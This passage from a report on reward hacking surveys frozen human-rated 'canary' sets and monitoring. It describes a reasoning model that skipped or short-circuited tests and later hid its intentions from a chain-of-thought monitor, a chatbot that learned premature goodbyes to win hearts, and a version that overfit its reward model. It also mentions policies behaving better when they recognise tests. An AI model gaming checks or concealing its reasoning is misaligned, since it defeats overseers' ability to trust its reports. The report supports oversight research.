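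A canary set can use the same idea without a long delay. Developers store the relevant facts with each prompt, such as the full specifications of three televisions, and reveal them to raters after the first rating. The raters then rate the response again, and a drop in the rating is a separate warning sign. This suits shopping, travel bookings and other choices with quick, factual outcomes. It is much harder for medical or career advice, where the outcome may take months and depends partly on luck, so good advice can end badly.

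### Tasks with many steps

In the cases so far, the raters could at least see the whole answer. When a policy works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, its final answer may be a short message that the work is finished and the tests pass, and both claims can be true even if the policy cheated.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes this in a training run for one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model had to change a program so that all its tests passed. It found one way to quit before all the tests had run and another to make the testing software skip them, and the two tricks spread to nearly every training environment. In some cases, it also read expected results out of the test files, or recovered a reference solution from files the developers had forgotten to remove.

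The researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating as the run progressed. These results come from a model, with a simple text search for the two widespread tricks as the standard:

| What the monitor could see | Share of the two tricks it caught | Share of its warnings that matched them |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final output and written reasoning | 95% | 77% |

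The last column probably understates how often the warnings were right, because the monitor was checking for any kind of cheating. If a model with access to every action missed 40% of the cases, a person who saw only the final message would surely miss more. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that training an assistant on feedback from people who can't see everything it does could teach it to deceive them.

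A rater needs the original files, every command and edit, the full test results and, where available, the model's written reasoning to judge such a task properly. The set also has to store a working copy of the environment, including any web pages the task uses, so that every checkpoint runs under the same conditions. As an invented example, a rater who spends 15 seconds per step needs 50 minutes to review a 200-step task, so a single check of 400 such tasks takes over 330 hours. Comparing two attempts side by side would take twice as long.

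An automatic monitor can select which attempts people read. If a policy cheats in 40 of 400 attempts, then at the rates in the table, a monitor with access to the reasoning would catch 38 of the 40 and flag about 49 attempts in total. People could read the flagged attempts and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results by group size, as in the earlier section on second scorers. The random sample is essential because the rates in the table come from two known tricks, and the monitor may be much worse at detecting a new one.

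When Baker and colleagues added the monitor's verdicts on a model's written reasoning to the reward, the model eventually learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. Developers who want raters to use this reasoning therefore have to keep it out of the reward, as they do with the canary ratings. A policy that recognises a canary task as a test might also behave better on it than in ordinary use, so the tasks should look like real work.

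## How often developers report using such sets

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many developers keep a frozen human-rated set. The closest evidence is a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which found that most of the major RLHF papers it covered didn't report how much their raters agreed. Papers that omit such a basic figure may well omit other checks too, so developers whose reports don't mention human ratings during training may still have collected them.

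*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a run in which the reward curves look healthy, nobody collects human preferences during training, and the damage is noticed only after release. The case is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Published accounts do show which parts of the method developers have used. Three of the most detailed come from Meta.

### Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest documented case to a canary set in the making of a released chatbot. Annotators wrote prompts, chose between two answers to each, and recorded how much better the chosen one was. They produced about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test their reward models, so the test set grew as the policy developed, but the comparisons already in it stayed fixed.

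The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the held-out helpfulness pairs. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators had called one answer "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% where they were nearly indifferent. Near-ties became much more common as the policy improved. If, to use invented shares, these four grades made up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch and 10%, 25%, 35% and 30% of a later one, overall agreement would fall from 67.9% to 62.7% even though agreement within each grade stayed the same. Reporting each grade separately avoids mistaking this shift for a decline in the reward model.

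For another test, three people rated answers to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale. Answers with higher ratings also had higher reward scores on average, and Touvron and colleagues call the reward models well calibrated, in a looser sense than the calibration of win rates in earlier sections. They don't report collecting these ratings again as the policy changed, so the test could validate the reward model but not reveal problems during a run.

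They were aware of Goodhart's law, and added a more general reward model, trained on public preference data, as a second scorer in case their main reward models drifted away from human preferences. They saw no divergence between the two, and suggest that frequent updates to the models may have prevented it. That is plausible, because each round brought new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers. But the main reward models had also trained partly on public preference data and may have shared errors with the second scorer, so the lack of divergence is only weak evidence that they still matched human preferences.

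To save money and time, the researchers chose among candidate policies by reward score and had people evaluate only the major versions. In the next round of annotation, they had the new and previous versions answer prompts, which let them compare the two at no extra cost. Each comparison is fair, but annotators wrote new and progressively harder prompts, so results from different rounds can't be compared directly as a single series.

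In the main human evaluation, three raters compared the responses to each of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. The largest Llama 2 chatbot won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% with ties counted as half. GPT-4, judging responses to a different set of prompts, gave the latest version a win rate above 60%, and Meta's reward models were more favourable still. The different prompts may explain some of this, but one would expect the same order if a scorer used in training overrates the policy most.

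The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, even though the models had been improving overall. People noticed this only when they read the answers. Each version had learned only from the best answers of the version before it. The researchers fixed the problem by training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

Timing helps explain why people rated versions and not checkpoints. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, at about 330 seconds each for the largest model, so a run of that model took about 18 to 37 hours. Human comparisons arrived once a week. A human check halfway through a run would have meant stopping to wait for ratings or keeping raters on call. The team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, but the paper doesn't say what they measured or how large a fall would end the run.

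### Reward scores and live reactions

A company with millions of users can compare reward scores with what those users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the ten versions, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version.

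This check uses fixed prompts, as a canary set does, but relies on live reactions instead of paid raters. The correlation is impressive, though ten cases leave some uncertainty (the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99). However, the researchers had not trained any of the ten versions directly on this reward, so the correlation shows that the scores work when no model is being trained to raise them, which is when a canary set is least needed.

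Han and colleagues then trained on the reward at two strengths, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users:

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts to friendly farewells, so the policy learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

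Hearts increased as the reward predicted, so comparing the reward only with users' reactions would not have revealed the reward hacking. The helpfulness score was a warning sign, but it was part of the training reward and so was not an independent check. The researchers identified the hack itself by reading replies. Raters shown whole conversations would probably have objected to the premature goodbyes, because they would have had no reason of their own to end the chat warmly.

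### The version that scored too well

A second Meta project gives the clearest published example of developers setting an alarm level based on a failure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, which the team measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much each user interacted with them (depth). Engagement is a poor substitute for quality, but it is at least independent of the reward model's scores.

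Before the public launch, annotators chatted with two versions at once and chose between their replies at every turn. The conversation then continued from a randomly chosen reply, so that neither version could steer it. People preferred each new version to its predecessor 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

This looks like a reward-human gap, but it may be only a difference in counting. The reward model's figure is the share of prompts on which it scored the new reply higher, by however little. Suppose it prefers the new reply on 57% of prompts and the old one on 43%, and expects people to agree with it 65% of the time in each case (the 65% is invented). Its predicted human win rate is then

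$$0.57\times 0.65 + 0.43\times 0.35 = 52\%$$

which is within the range that people gave.

After the launch, the team compared each new version with the old one on live users for a week. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The exception was version 12, where depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. It also had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on prompts from ordinary users, 70.7%, against a usual range of 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. (A caption in the paper describes these as two reward models trained on different traffic, not two sets of prompts.)

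Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning. They also aim for a reward model win rate of 60% and keep it below 65%, so a very high score is a reason not to release a model. Because each model is compared with the previous one, this rule limits how much each version can change from the last.

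The evidence for the 65% limit is thin because it comes from one failure in eight releases. The three later versions stayed under the limit and did well, but most earlier versions had also stayed under it, so the limit could as easily be 62% or 68%. Both warning signs appeared in the same version, so nobody can tell which of them matters. The cause is also unclear. The team noticed a surge in emojis in version 12, but version 11 had one too and increased depth by 18.2%.

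In a separate experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the policy's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 steps. They attributed this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A canary set could detect a habit like that, but retraining the reward model wouldn't fix it.

The same paper gives unusually direct evidence that old comparisons go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of test pairs from the September batch, but on only 57.2% of those collected the next month. Changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop, because the October prompts may also have differed. After retraining on data up to December, the reward model scored between 73% and 76% on each of the four batches.

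The team also tested how much the number of raters matters. When they scored a reward model against one randomly chosen verdict per pair, training on new comparisons seemed to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators all agreed, the same training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. Higher scores are expected on unanimous pairs because they are easier, but the larger gain suggests that single verdicts had obscured most of the model's improvement.

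### A tally of eight accounts

Two smaller projects show what teams without Meta's resources do. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), GPT-5-nano compared a small policy's answers with reference answers, and two of the researchers checked its judgments on 200 comparisons drawn from all the checkpoints. They gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, against GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports GPT-5-nano's overall average, but because the sample pools the checkpoints, its win rates could have been too low early in the run and too high later, with the errors cancelling out.

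The *Rufus-Air* developers used a public reward model and collected no new human labels. Their experience suggests that a reward model's results on stored pairs may not predict how well it judges the policy's own answers. Of the public datasets they considered, HelpSteer3 had the widest average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers, which would normally suggest that the reward model understood it well. Yet the reward model had trouble judging the policy's answers to HelpSteer3 prompts consistently during training.

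The table covers these accounts and the others in which researchers trained a policy on a learned reward and described their checks in some detail. It lists only the checks they reported, so a team not listed for a check may still have run it.

| Part of the method | Accounts that report it |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons kept out of training to test the reward model | Stiennon and colleagues; Bai and colleagues; Touvron and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
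| Human judgments of successive policies | Ziegler and colleagues (then reused for training); Stiennon and colleagues (separate runs); Bai and colleagues (checkpoints); Touvron and colleagues (major versions); Han and colleagues (live reactions); Nie and colleagues (versions before launch); *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (pooled checkpoints) |
| A second scorer | Bai and colleagues; Touvron and colleagues; Nie and colleagues; *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* |
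| A numerical alarm level based on the reward or ratings | Nie and colleagues |

None of the eight teams describes the whole method, in which people repeatedly rate fresh answers to fixed prompts during one run, with a limit set beforehand. Bai and colleagues came close, but their crowdworkers wrote their own prompts. Each part of the method has been practical for at least one team, and most teams used more than one.

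The proportions in the table are very weak evidence of how common these practices are. Seven of the eight accounts include some human judgment of successive policies, but they were chosen because they discuss evaluation at length, and three of them come from one company. None covers a current flagship model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the table can't establish whether the largest developers use canary sets now. Public information about their training is scarce. According to Lambert, even the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown.

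### Why developers may go without

In mathematics and programming, many developers no longer need human ratings for the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that programs which check answers avoid the cost and noise of human judgment. These programs often give no feedback on the steps before the final answer, so some developers add a learned reward that scores each step. The researchers warn that these learned rewards can lead to severe reward hacking. A team using one may therefore need an independent check on the reward but have no human ratings to use for it.

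The same happens when the reward comes from other models. Lambert writes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human data. A canary set is a small addition to an existing contract for a developer who already buys human comparisons, but a team that has never hired raters would have to find them, then write and test instructions, just for this check.

Scheduling is probably a bigger obstacle than money for that second developer. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. If a comparison costs $5 (an invented price), 20 checks of 400 comparisons would cost $40,000, or 8% of that contract. But suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and buyers of specialist work in fields like mathematics have to book weeks in advance. The first batches also often contain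 many unusable ratings while everyone learns the task. A training run that lasts a day or two is too short for this process unless the developers have reserved trained raters before it starts.

Developers also have little public material to copy. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. Contracts for supplying such data often forbid publication by default. Large public collections such as HelpSteer3 can provide stored pairs for a first test of a reward model, but the answers come from other people's models, so a team has to collect ratings of its own policy's fresh answers itself.

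Training software automatically provides other measurements. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide for teams smaller than the major laboratories, von Csefalvay (2025) recommends four for reinforcement learning: the reward, the KL divergence, how often the algorithm has to limit the size of an update, and the length of the answers. None uses human ratings. He advises measuring the average length of the starting model's answers first and investigating if it later changes by more than 30%.

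That would catch a policy that pads its answers, and it costs so little that every developer should do it. It would have missed the goodbyes in the experiment by Han and colleagues, where the aggressive version's average length changed by only 2%. In von Csefalvay's experience, a failed reinforcement learning run costs three to five times as much as a failed run of ordinary fine-tuning, partly because people spend time working out what went wrong. If so, a few hundred human ratings would cost little compared with a failed run.

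Being able to test a new version on their users gives large companies another reason to do without paid raters. Nie and colleagues relied on human comparisons before launch, when there was no live traffic, and on week-long live tests afterwards. Live tests cover what people really ask, at a scale no group of raters can match. But they also reward whatever users happen to respond to, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, and they expose people to a fault while measuring it. Each of Meta's tests typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic, so users in the test group had version 12 for a week before anyone knew it was worse.
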